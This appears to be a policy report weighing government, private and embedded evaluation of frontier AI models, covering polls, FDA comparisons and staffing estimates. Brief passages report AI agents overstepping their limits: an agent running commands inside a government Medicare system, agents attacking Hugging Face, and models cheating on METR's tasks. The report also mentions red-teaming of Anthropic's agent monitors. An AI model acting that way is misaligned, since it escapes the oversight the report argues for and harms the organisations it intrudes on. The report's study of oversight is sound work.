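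A warning can be slow to reach the right people even when a government has good connections. Australian officials took nine days to pass on OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, and whoever read it first had to recognise that it was important. Someone who had run similar tests would probably have seen at once that an agent running commands inside a government system was serious, and would have known which logs to ask OpenAI for.

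A small team with security clearance could run secret tests and issue warnings without re-running every developer's benchmarks. It could design and judge a few tests a year on nuclear, biological and cyber threats, keep in touch with the agencies that would have to respond, and use contractors for much of the engineering. The team would need regular practice, as any reviewer does, and would still depend on other testers to find the many problems that don't involve secrets.

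## Does public trust require tests run by the state?

A government test can find something that everyone else missed without changing anyone's mind about AI. Supporters of state testing still often appeal to the public, and they tend to conflate two arguments. They predict that people will trust AI more if a public body tests it. They also argue that when a decision imposes risks on everyone, someone who answers to the public should gather the evidence for it, whether or not trust rises. Polls can't settle whether that principle is right, though they can help test the prediction about trust.

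### Support for testing

Most American voters support government testing when a pollster describes it to them. In June 2026, *AI Toplines* (2026) reported a survey of 1,007 likely voters by AIPI, an advocacy group. Respondents read that government experts would test the most advanced models before release for national-security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, followed by a sentence from each side of the debate. Support was 59%, with 23% opposed. When asked whether companies should have to submit their models for government review or be free to choose, 65% preferred the requirement and 22% the choice. Both options put the government in charge of the review, so the answers show a preference for compulsion but not for state testers over private ones.

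Support is higher still for more ordinary systems. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults about AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. After reading a briefing and arguments from both sides, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, even though between 59% and 69% had found the arguments against regulation convincing. However, testing a program for biased hiring decisions is quite different from testing whether a model can help someone with pathogens.

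British polls on AI are mostly about laws and powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024, and 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. When asked who should be most responsible for safe use, with more than one answer allowed, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies. A year later, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), and 85% wanted stronger laws. Diffusion's summary of the same survey, *UK AI Compass*, reports that 78% want AISI or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe.

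### Trust in the tester

Support for government testing falls when pollsters offer an alternative. A Gallup survey, which Public Citizen dates to September 2025, asked American adults who should conduct safety tests before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts and only 48% chose the government. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) asked whom people trusted to govern AI in general, and the federal government came last, behind even the technology companies. But in June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, and more chose the government.

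| Poll of Americans | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge a model? | not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) overstated its result. It announced that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, but left out the 56% who didn't feel familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The question was also about a public dispute between the Trump administration and one company, and 38% of Republicans sided with the government.

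"Independent experts" is also ambiguous. Someone who chose it may have wanted testers independent of the companies, which might include a government institute like AISI, or testers independent of the government as well. The name used for the public body also matters. When the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, "national government regulatory agencies" ranked above technology companies, whereas Fathom's "federal government" ranked below them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its wording deserves some caution, but people may well think better of a regulator than of the government it belongs to.

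*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at least six out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people picked "none of the above" than any other answer. The researchers interpret this as having no opinion, though it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. Those who did choose an institution most often picked partnerships between countries or between government and business. This question was also about operating the systems, which is a different job from testing them.

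People who distrust the government could easily distrust its tests too. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 31% of people in the United States trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% in Singapore. In Britain, 80% of Stone's respondents distrusted the government's ability to control AI. In his focus groups, a civil servant complained that people from the leading laboratories filled the government's advisory bodies. People who share that suspicion may not be reassured by AISI's hires from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, even though those hires are a large part of why its tests are any good.

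But people who distrust a government can still want it to act. If 85% of Stone's respondents want stronger laws and 80% distrust the government, at least 65% hold both views. In the AIPI poll, 94% of Democrats disapproved of President Trump's performance, yet 56% supported testing by his administration's experts and 70% wanted review to be mandatory. They may have been thinking of the presidency rather than Trump, or they may have preferred an unreliable check to none. Either way, they might not believe a test that found no problems.

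### Would state tests raise trust?

Those who think testing builds confidence can point to what people say would reassure them. Parker (2025) argues in *Great (public) expectations* that ensuring AI is "safe before sale" is imperative to building public confidence. Just Capital, which surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, found that 78% of daily AI users supported pausing or slowing development to evaluate each release more carefully, and that users expected this to build trust. Neither source shows that the evaluator must be a government. People are also not very good at predicting what would change their own attitudes.

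The little evidence on whether state testing raises public trust is discouraging. By May 2026 the American testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults the following month, found that trust in AI was still low and had hardly changed in a year, although more people were using it. Most Americans have probably never heard of the centre, so this is a poor test of whether its work could reassure them. American officials have inspected meat plants for much longer, over a century, but Gallup found that only 49% of parents with young children were confident in the government on food safety in 2024, down from 67% in 2019. Inspection didn't prevent that fall, though confidence might be even lower without it.

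A survey experiment could provide better evidence than any of this. Researchers could show people the same test result, attribute it at random to the developer, a private evaluator or a government institute, and then ask whether they would use the model. They should include a bad result as well as a good one, because a tester is of little use if people believe only its good results.

Higher trust may not be the right aim. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that institutions should try to be trustworthy and give people the means to judge whether they are. If a government seal led people to trust a dangerous model, state testing would have raised trust but left them worse off.

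### Value judgements inside a test

The second argument starts from the observation that testing cannot determine how much risk to accept. Richard Rudner, an American philosopher of science, pointed out in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

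The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous, and suppose that releasing a dangerous model is *k* times as bad as holding back a harmless one. Holding the model back is then the better choice if *pk* > 1 − *p*, or

*p* > 1/(*k* + 1).

In an earlier example, a clean report left a 2.6% chance of danger if the developer's test was good and 13.6% if it was poor. Someone who sets *k* at 20 has a threshold of 4.8% and would release the model after the good test but not after the poor one. With *k* at 5, the threshold is 16.7%, and they would release it after either test. With *k* at 50, the threshold is 2%, and they would not release it even after the good test. People who agree about the evidence can therefore reach different decisions because they weigh a catastrophe against a delay differently.

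A developer has no special authority on that question, and it would choose a lower *k* than the public would, since it loses the most from a delay and would suffer little of the harm a model might cause. A panel of excellent scientists has no special authority either. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by such experts "guardianship", and argued that knowing a lot about weapons doesn't make anyone better at the moral trade-offs in weapons policy. In a democracy, the public should be able to challenge and remove people who make such trade-offs for everyone else. Customers can leave a company and shareholders can replace its board, but someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped to design may be neither a customer nor a shareholder.

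Voters have some control over companies because they can elect legislators who regulate them, but that control is weak if the law leaves the important choices open. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 call on developers to assess the most serious risks but largely don't define how. Each company then decides which paths to harm to study and how much uncertainty to accept.

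Choosing what to test is perhaps the most political decision in testing. The AI Security Institute concentrates on risks that could do the most harm, areas where government has special expertise, and work that others aren't already doing. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out some public concerns. Half of the respondents to an Ada Lovelace Institute survey were concerned about biased content from systems like ChatGPT. When ministers gave the AI Security Institute its current name in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the accountability argument, ministers are the right people to make this decision, because anyone who dislikes it can campaign against them. But the decision also shows that a state tester won't necessarily test for what the public fears. In the same survey, 50% of people felt that decisions about AI didn't represent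 their views, and only 27% felt that they did.

State testers are accountable to voters only indirectly. AISI's staff answer to a minister, who answers to Parliament, and few elections will be decided by a threshold for hacking tests. A model released in California can also harm people in Kenya, who cannot vote out the American or British governments whose officials tested it. Supporters can reply that imperfect accountability is better than none, which seems right, but state testing is still only a partial remedy.

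### Deciding without testing

Perhaps officials only need to make the decision, and someone else can supply the facts. A House of Commons committee thinks accountable ministers should set the acceptable level of risk, and a minister could do that with evidence from a private laboratory. Another American philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, gave Rudner a similar answer in 1956. He thought scientists could report the probability that a hypothesis is true and leave others to act on it, instead of accepting or rejecting the hypothesis themselves.

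This works well if the tester's number doesn't depend on value judgements, but in AI testing it often does. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. If a minister had set a limit of 100 hours, METR's choice of counting method would have decided whether Sol exceeded it.

The philosopher Heather Douglas found the same problem in research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted a different number of tumours each time, because they had to decide how to classify borderline cases. The last review, which the paper industry paid for, found fewer cancers than the first. An official who received only the count would have relied on the pathologists' judgement without knowing that they had made one. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue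 that, in modelling AI risk, one can't cleanly separate the choice of who builds and validates a model from technical choices about its structure and evidence.

Officials can deal with much of this without running the software themselves. Before a contractor starts, they can specify the risk, the threshold, the minimum effort and the treatment of cheating. They can also require separate results when an unforeseen choice comes up, as METR provided for Sol. They need to know which choices matter to write that specification, and they learn some of this through practice. That is a reason for government to design tests and judge the results, but not for a civil servant to re-run an existing test whose rules officials have already approved. On grounds of accountability alone, designing tests, the most expensive level of government capacity, is therefore easier to defend than re-running them, the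 middle level.

AISI thinks third-party evaluations have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, and it attributes that benefit to evaluations by "governments or other third parties". The only extra benefit it claims for a state body is the use of national-security information. Private testers can have conflicts of interest of their own, but AISI doesn't suggest that only a government can be independent.

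### Secret results

Trust and accountability both depend on what a government does with its results, and governments keep many of them secret. AISI has published detailed reports on several named models. It also published an account of the attacks that its own agents carried out in July 2026, which is better evidence of honesty than favourable reports are, because it embarrassed the institute as well as the developers. The American centre has released results on some models but has published less about what it finds.

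AISI gives three main reasons for secrecy. Its results can show people how to misuse a model or remove its safeguards. Developers hand over commercial secrets along with unreleased models, so AISI restricts access to named groups of staff and gives each company and each pre-release exercise a code name. AISI also wants to protect its tests from the companies, so it wants developers to promise not to log them and looks for ways to make its results credible without revealing its full method. Officials at the American centre can't lawfully publish everything from classified tests.

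These are good reasons, but the more warnings a government withholds, the less its silence reassures the public. Suppose again that 20% of models are dangerous and that a government test catches 90% of those and, for simplicity, never raises a false alarm. If the government publishes every warning, a tested model with no published warning has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If it publishes only half of its warnings, the chance is 12.1%. If it publishes none, the chance is still 20%, and the public learns nothing about a model's safety from hearing that officials have tested it. If a government could be relied on to block dangerous models, the release itself would be reassuring, but the American centre has no power to block them.

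Secrecy weakens the argument from trust more than the argument from accountability, because people can't be reassured by results they never see, but their representatives can examine secret work on their behalf. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, already does this for the intelligence agencies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask AI companies under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. A committee with the right clearances could ask the government's testers the same question.

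Ministerial control makes a state testing institute accountable to the public, but it also lets a minister press the institute to bury a result that embarrasses a favoured company. Official statistics face this problem too, and in 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers an early look at its figures. A testing institute could adopt a similar rule, under which ministers choose the risks and thresholds but its chief scientist decides what to publish and when.

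One critique of state testing, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, proposes independent institutes at universities or non-profits, with stable funding and enough computing power, that would publish their methods and results. If such institutes got proper access, their published findings would probably raise public confidence more than secret government findings would. The public seems to value openness at least as much as state control. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose their safety results, the same share wanted independent review before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

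Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of information. For a state tester, the public tier could be a register of every evaluation, with each entry opened when the test begins so that nobody could quietly drop one that went badly. Each entry would list the model, the broad area of risk, the effort spent and the verdict. AISI's advance plans and draft reports would already supply most of this. Only people with clearance would see the prompts and the details of any weapon.

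Sometimes publishing even a verdict is dangerous, because it tells attackers which model to use. If the model runs on the developer's servers, officials can wait to publish until the company has fixed the safeguards. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that finds a serious danger in one may never have a safe time to tell the public.

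## Do other safety regulators test products themselves?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Americans rely on to keep dangerous medicines off the market, requires companies to test their own drugs and send it the evidence. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, its drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", though it does some research on standards. This is probably the best counterexample to the claim that AI oversight fails unless government staff run tests.

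### What the FDA does instead

A company can ask the FDA to assess its plan for a trial before the trial starts. The two sides then try to agree on who may take part, the dose, the outcomes that will count and how the company will analyse them. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018) allows 45 days for this and excludes trials that have already begun. Once the agency agrees, it won't change its position on these points unless a substantial scientific problem emerges, but the agreement doesn't guarantee approval. The agency also warns that it probably won't allow a claim on the label unless the company specified the objective in advance and corrected for testing several things at once.

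These rules address the same problem that arose when AI companies tried many versions on Chatbot Arena and published the best. A drug company that has committed to one outcome and one analysis can't switch to whichever gave the best result. An AI regulator could likewise agree with a developer on a test harness, a minimum level of effort and a danger threshold before testing starts, without needing a laboratory.

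After the trial, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews the data and often redoes part of the analysis. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, from an archived FDA guide to drug review, gives the example of a medical reviewer who checks whether the drug works in a group of patients that the company didn't analyse separately. A reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count may also repeat the calculation with a different selection.

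FDA reviewers can do this because they have the data on each patient, which the editors and peer reviewers of medical journals usually don't. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that some experts see a pattern in which important trials meet their main goal, but the FDA's analysis then reveals critical risks or flaws in the method. In one case, the agency's review raised concerns about deaths linked to delayed treatment and adverse reactions, which the published results hadn't made clear.

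The FDA also checks that the data are real. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the reviewer helps an inspector decide which trial sites to visit and which data to examine. Inspectors check whether the site assigned treatments at random and followed the rules on who could take part, and they review deaths and serious adverse events patient by patient. The FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* reports 609 completed inspections of the people who run trial sites. About four-fifths required no action, 110 called for voluntary corrections and 15 called for official action. Common faults included poor records, departures from the trial plan and failure to report adverse events.

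This work takes many experts. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the staff supporting drug review at 5,153 full-time equivalents. The agency spent about $1.76 billion on drug review that year, over three-quarters of it from fees paid by drug companies. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) gives the American AI testing centre's budget as $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press figure. Even so, the FDA spends that much on drug review in about three days.

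Even this expertise can shrink quickly. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, from the newsletter of the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the drug centre lost 746 staff and gained six in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Reviews continued at their usual pace, but a standard review takes ten months, so it was too early to tell whether settled procedures can survive a sudden loss of staff.

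The FDA checks companies' trials and helps design them, but doesn't repeat them. Its example shows that a regulator can protect the public without running tests itself, but doesn't support the idea that a few well-read sceptics would be enough.

### Nine systems of oversight

Sexton, who works for the think tank Third Way, argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for AI. But the three are regulated in different ways. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of them after they go on sale.

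Stein and colleagues looked for a pattern in nine regulatory systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. For each system, they recorded who develops the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

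They then rated each industry's "criticality" on four factors: how uncertain the risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. They also measured market concentration, or how far a few firms dominate the industry. Public bodies did more of the work where criticality and concentration were high. They suggest that high stakes make independence more important than efficiency, and that a government can keep up with the checks more easily when there are few firms.

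| | Aircraft | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about risks | Medium | Low |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Medium | Low |
| Cost of verifying claims | High | Medium |
| Sensitivity of information | High | High |
| Market concentration | High | Low |
| Who does the checking | Public bodies take part in every step | Private auditors, with public bodies checking the auditors |

The ratings come from rough proxies. Stein and colleagues measured uncertainty by the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in development, and possible harm by the British government's register of national risks. Some results look odd. Radio devices get a high rating for sensitivity because of export controls, although the paper's main argument treats information about them as less sensitive. Their concentration score of 557 also falls in the band the paper defines as medium,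 not low.

The researchers acknowledge that they have too few cases to establish cause and effect. They describe who does the checking but don't measure whether it works, and they assume that oversight works best when the auditor's strengths suit the industry. Aviation ranks second of the nine cases for public involvement, yet the FAA missed the flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX.

A high rank also doesn't mean that officials run tests. Stein and colleagues place the FDA's oversight of medical devices among the four systems in which a public body takes part in every step. But they define collecting evidence largely as getting access to information, so a regulator can do it by inspecting a factory or demanding records. The device industry is one of the least concentrated of the nine, which suggests that governments will take on a lot of work even in a market with many companies if the product is dangerous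 enough.

### How many people would AI need?

Stein and colleagues also estimated how many officials work on these checks, and scaled the numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, when its revenue was $25 billion.

| System | Estimated staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
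| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

They conclude that if AI remains highly critical and concentrated, a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU will need hundreds of people for this work. They expect it to need mostly technical specialists if it does the checking itself, and more generalists if it mainly oversees private auditors. The table only loosely supports this difference in staffing, since the few officials who oversee company auditors are mostly technical too.

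The staff numbers are estimates. For aviation, the researchers took an FAA division of 5,140 people, assumed that its three areas of responsibility had equal shares, counted four-fifths of one share, and added part of a second division. Scaling by revenue is also a problem, because the nuclear cybersecurity market is so small that its 40 officials become as many as 2,000. AI revenue could also double without any increase in the number of frontier models, and the researchers accept that an industry's size doesn't necessarily reflect how much checking it needs.

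Their second method may be more useful, because it starts from the work to be done. They asked eleven specialists from AI developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to examine one model. The estimates are for one to three years after early 2024 and assume that AI proves highly critical. Four kinds of test would each need 10 to 100 people for a month: red-teaming by weapons experts, elicitation with extra tools, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its wider effects on society. Judging the test evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month.

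Running those four kinds of test on 12 models a year would take between 40 and 400 full-time staff, while judging the results would take 3 to 20. By these figures, the EU unit that oversees the most capable models, with about 36 people, could judge the evidence on a new model every month but couldn't run all the tests. AISI, with about 250 people, might manage both if the lower estimates are right. The ranges are wide and the specialists were guessing about a young field, but no plausible correction would make testing need as few staff as judging.

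### Which tests would government run?

Stein and colleagues turn the pattern they found into a three-step procedure for deciding who should do a particular check. A government first asks how critical the check is. If the risks are poorly understood or the results could help an attacker, a public body should do the check or appoint the auditor, rather than let the developer choose one. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently, because a large volume of routine checks would overwhelm a public body. Finally, it picks the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers. For AI, this procedure divides the work roughly as follows.

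| Check | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, with grey-box or white-box access | Public bodies, or experts they appoint |
| Standard benchmarks, with black-box access | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Review of a developer's risk management and emergency plans | Private auditors under public oversight |
| Review of a developer's security against theft and intrusion | Mostly private auditors, except where the information is too sensitive |

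Stein and colleagues want the people who test for the gravest risks to be independent of the developer, but they can be appointed experts rather than civil servants. They suggest that a team could combine officials, outside experts and senior staff from the developer. Their procedure therefore supports public control of the most sensitive tests more than it supports a large government laboratory.

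It assigns benchmark testing to private auditors because benchmarks are relatively standardised and require little sensitive information. That was reasonable in 2024, when many benchmarks consisted of questions and answers. The reasoning applies less well to tests of agents, whose scores can depend heavily on the harness. Officials who oversee private benchmark testing would need to know enough to ask which harness the auditor used and why.

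The procedure also can't determine how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues average all their factors into a score from 1 to 3, giving radio devices 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. They give AI a range from 1.7 to 2.86 because experts disagree about how much harm it could do. Someone who expects little harm can follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private auditors.

### Are AI models enough like drugs?

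The FDA can rely on companies' trials partly because specialists broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. It generally expects two trials, to check that the first result didn't come from chance or bias. By the usual statistical convention, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials.

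A second AI test helps less if it has the same weakness as the first. Suppose a test misses 60% of dangerous models because the testers haven't found the right way to elicit the dangerous ability. An independent test that also misses 60% would cut the share that gets past both to 36%. If the second team uses the same prompts and harness, the share stays close to 60%. The FDA can ask for another trial of a familiar kind, but an AI regulator needs someone to think of a different test.

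Careless testing also affects drug trials and AI evaluations differently. When a company is trying to show that a drug works, missed doses and bad records usually make the drug look weaker, so the company has a reason to run the trial well. When a developer tests for a dangerous ability, careless work makes the model look safer. Drug companies face a similar temptation with side effects, because missing them makes the drug look better, and that is a good reason for inspectors to examine deaths and adverse events so closely. Most of the results that matter to an AI regulator come from tests where carelessness makes the product look safer.

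Drugs also change less than AI models do. Every patient who takes a given pill gets the same compound, and the FDA approves it for a stated use. A developer can update a model after release, and customers can connect it to new tools that make it more capable. Trial records are therefore a better guide to a drug's effects than a developer's logs are to a model's behavior.

The FDA's approach is also hard to copy because its reviews are slow. Even a priority drug review takes six months, and Sexton points out that developers release frontier models on a timescale of months. If a regulator agreed on a test with a developer and then spent ten months reviewing the result, the test might no longer be useful.

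These differences mostly strengthen the case for government testing. A reviewer with no settled method to check against has to rely more on judgement, which people may need to run tests to acquire. Repeating an AI test is also much easier than repeating a drug trial, which takes a long time and exposes more patients to an unproven treatment. AISI's most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks, and repeating a test does no known harm to the model. The FDA's decision not to repeat trials is therefore weak evidence that an AI regulator should not repeat tests.

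The need for direct testing may be temporary. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, continued access to companies' information helped public bodies learn enough to write more standardised guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the checking. A government could likewise test AI models itself while the methods are new, then hand over each kind of test once specialists agree on how to do it. That could take a long time if new models keep making the methods obsolete.

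But the lack of settled methods can also count against government testing. If nobody knows how to test a model well enough to show that it is safe, officials don't either. AISI itself thinks the science is too immature for an independent evaluation to certify safety. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug when the evidence is inadequate, because the company has to prove its case. An AI regulator that applied the same rule strictly might have to block every frontier model. If it relaxed the rule, it would be approving models based on tests that its own scientists don't trust.

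The FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to drugs that patients need urgently, based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials, and the agency can withdraw approval if they don't confirm the benefit. Most tests of dangerous AI abilities also use surrogates, such as finding a hidden flag on a test system instead of breaking into a real one. Drug researchers can follow patients to check whether a surrogate predicted their health, but AI testers can't let a model attack real companies to check whether finding the flag predicts real break-ins. If a government ran the test instead of the developer, the score would be more independent, but the government still wouldn't know how well it predicted what the model could do in the real world.

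Supporters of government approval for AI models have partly accepted this problem. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of an approval system, but recommends starting preparatory work before regulators apply it to frontier models. Sexton thinks that decisions to block or release a model should be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and that defenders of critical infrastructure should get access first.

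If the tests aren't good enough yet, a public laboratory could still help improve them. Its staff could try several methods on the same model, measure how much the results differ, and publish which methods missed abilities that others found. Companies have less reason to do this work, because it would mainly produce evidence that their earlier reassurances were weak. Stein and colleagues also advise public institutes to develop a science of evaluation by conducting audits themselves. For now, this is a better argument for a research body like AISI than for an agency that certifies models as safe.

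## Could independent private evaluators do the work instead?

Until there is a settled way to test AI models, a government could reasonably leave the work to whoever does it best, which may not be a government body. METR and Apollo Research already test unreleased models from leading developers. Some people who want much more oversight of AI would rather build on organisations like these than on the civil service.

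Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that private evaluators could do the work in the United States. He thinks the federal government lacks the talent to watch AI companies closely, while private evaluators can hire and grow quickly. Several departments are also competing to run AI policy, so if one builds up expertise and another wins, that expertise may go to waste. A private evaluator could work for whichever department won. Leicht also expects laboratory staff to talk more freely to evaluators they already know, and he thinks a company's internal chat channel would go quiet if government experts joined it.

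His last reason would apply even to a government with excellent testers. He thinks oversight now requires outsiders to work inside AI companies, and he doesn't want people in the government's chain of command to have that kind of presence in private business.

### A profession of AI auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe how a private system could work. Commercial and non-profit auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare each company's practices with the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. One aim is to avoid relying "entirely on governments" for technical expertise and speed.

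The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before the company sells it, as OpenAI's internal model did in Australia. Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: people misusing the model, the model misbehaving, theft of the model or its users' data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They would need to interview staff and see the model's internal workings, how the company trained it and divides up its computing power, and the records of the company's safety decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive to share at all.

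Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much auditors must rely on the company's word. They want frontier AI generally to meet the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and the leading developers to reach the next level soon. That would require auditors to see more non-public information and examine the company more broadly. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Auditors would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when the company changed something important.

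To keep auditors independent, the plan would require them to disclose financial ties and use standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The plan is less definite about who should pay, and calls only for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

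*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to appoint and pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. The law would make companies pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't pick its own. The evaluator's pay wouldn't depend on the result or on how many faults it found. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by withholding it.

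Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid what happened with credit-rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The Gujarat experiment also supports their approach, since auditors there reported more truthfully when factories neither chose nor paid them. But they acknowledge that many of the bodies their system needs don't exist yet.

### Working inside the company

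An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access close to that of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

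Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start with three subjects: how well a company monitors its internal agents, whether those agents can get around their limits, and whether its models behave as intended throughout their development and use. Evaluators would be present at the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would disclose whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A senior employee would have to respond to the findings. Serious problems that the company didn't fix would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body.

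In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then promised that his company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic has since put part of this in place. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require certain defined kinds of redaction, and METR may criticise those redactions in public.

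Only METR is in the top of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. There is no sign that SecureBio has softened anything, but an evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. The approval requirement also falls short of Anthropic's own standard. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company says an evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish.

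METR's work at Anthropic has also produced the best evidence so far that deep access is worth having. In August Anthropic published a report that included its view of the risks from using AI to speed up its own research. METR saw a private version of the report and much internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

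An official who read only the public report would have got the wrong impression. Testing a finished model would not have corrected it, because the question was how fast the company was improving its models internally. The inquiry also took little staff time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, plus about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

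However, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this project began before the company's September commitment and is separate from it. The project shows what evaluators can learn from deep access, but the permanent arrangement is still unproven.

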